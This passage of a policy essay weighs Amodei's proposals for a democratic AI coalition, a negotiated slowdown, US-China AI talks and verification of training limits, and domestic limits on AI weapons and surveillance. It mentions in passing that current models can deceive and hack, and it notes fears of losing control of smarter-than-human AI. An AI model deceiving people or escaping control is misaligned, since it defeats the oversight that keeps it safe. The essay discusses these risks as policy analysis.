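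In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies to hold this lead. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The coalition's members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another against AI attacks, agree on safety standards and reject AI-powered repression at home. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and he hopes the benefits would eventually attract the whole world.

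Two days after Amodei first set out a version of this strategy in October 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked it in *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark argued that developers were much closer to building smarter-than-human AI than to knowing how to control it. If that is still true when such AI arrives, he argued, a democracy will gain nothing by winning the race, because it won't be able to control the AI. He called the strategy a suicide race. He wanted each government to impose safety standards on its own AI companies, as it does on drug makers, and to allow "tool AI" built for particular jobs. He expected China to impose such standards because the CCP would not want to lose power to a machine.

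In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to build superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could itself start one. China's policy in 2025 fits his reading fairly well. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including adoption of over 70% by 2027. But DeepSeek openly aims to build human-level AI, and even if the government is not racing now, it could decide to start.

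Tegmark's objection is the more serious one for Amodei because it would hold even if China were racing as hard as it could. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in effect that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A company in a commercial race also has strong reasons not to conclude that AI can't be built safely, since that conclusion would make it stop.

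A lead over China helps with safety only if the leader uses the time to work on safety. American companies also compete with one another, so each has a reason to use the time to get ahead. Amodei proposes binding them all with a common legal framework, which does not yet exist.

The coalition would also have to restrain its strongest member. Amodei would leave each country full authority over its own affairs, so if the United States used AI against its own citizens, the other members could protest but could hardly expel the country that designs most of the chips. Caplan's fear of power built for protection applies here, and the proposal does little to address it. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also argues that one group of countries cannot govern a risk as large as the one Amodei describes. It proposes that the United Nations work out how to verify safety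 rules and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central part in writing them.

### Agreement with autocracies

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow down. He attributed the change to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face.

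He still thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time were too weak for studying these dangers, and he compares the attempt to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent both.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check what it was really doing. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

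The third step would begin with narrow agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory testing of powerful models before release. A later agreement might set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He also thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate, so he wants export controls and talks at the same time.

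China's official position conflicts with that combination. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups based on ideology, wants the United Nations to take a leading role, and accepts that AI should always stay under human control. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. These principles serve China's interests, since they would give it access to chips and protect its domestic use of AI from criticism. But many countries that will never build a leading model also have reason to dislike a small group of countries deciding who may buy chips.

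The September essay drew the reaction this history would suggest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

The American and Chinese governments nevertheless share some interests. As Amodei says of biological weapons, even dictatorships do not want massive terrorist attacks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their officials had also met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks, though the talks did not continue.

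US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within regular trade consultations. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House on a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release.

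EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Both reports predate the summit, so they do not establish whether the exchange took place. Even if it did, a warning channel, like the Cold War telephone hotlines, can prevent a misunderstanding but does not limit what either side builds.

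A real slowdown would need verification. Anthropic, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says that leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks that arms control does not suit AI at all, because Cold War treaties worked by counting and capping missiles, while AI is a general technology that depends on industry, talent and energy. It also thinks that slowing everyone else down mainly helps China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) agrees that traditional arms control fits AI badly, but suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

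The objection is right about software, which anyone can copy in secret, but it is weaker for the largest training runs. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and inspectors could count its chips. It would be harder to find out whether those chips were serving ordinary customers or training a forbidden model without revealing each side's secrets, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do this between rivals. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now. That seems sensible even if an agreement is not close, because inspectors will need years to develop methods that both governments trust.

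### Limits on what democracies do

A democracy can limit its own use of AI without waiting for China. In his June essay, Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. Weapons used abroad would need oversight from someone other than the commander. For example, a court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey lawful oversight.

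This would restore some of the protection a country loses when AI weapons replace soldiers, who can refuse illegal orders. But an off switch works only if the government cannot secretly disconnect it, and judges may take weeks to rule on an action that a drone carries out in seconds. Training weapons to obey the law also assumes that developers can reliably control what AI does, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

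Amodei would also stop American agencies from buying personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Internet and phone companies hold enormous amounts of such data, and AI makes it possible to analyse all of it. The House of Representatives passed a bill with this aim in April 2024, but it did not become law. Congress could adopt this limit without any new technology or treaty, and it would protect people regardless of when powerful AI arrives.

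A more unusual proposal would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a tax claim, the right to AI at least as capable as the government's. That would partly answer his worry about populations with no powerful AI to defend them. The contest would still be unequal, because the government would have police files that the citizen's AI was not allowed to see.

Existing law tends not to cover the uses of AI that pose these dangers. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, also lets governments exclude national security. An intelligence service that wanted to map a population's political loyalties would probably claim the national security exemption.

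Companies need limits too. Amodei suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products to manipulate public opinion. He also wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models after independent testing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Voluntary promises do little to address that concern, since a company can drop them when they become expensive. A law would be better, though it would give officials power over companies they dislike, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War suggests. Amodei would confine that power to four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and add protections against political favouritism.

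Amodei hopes that democracies can turn the limits they set themselves into an international taboo, with the worst uses of AI treated as crimes against humanity. Prosecutions would be unlikely at first, because China, Russia and the United States do not belong to the International Criminal Court. A taboo could still make companies reluctant to sell systems for these uses, and give governments a reason to punish those that did. But smaller countries will have little reason to respect the taboo if the democracies proposing it keep the same tools for themselves.
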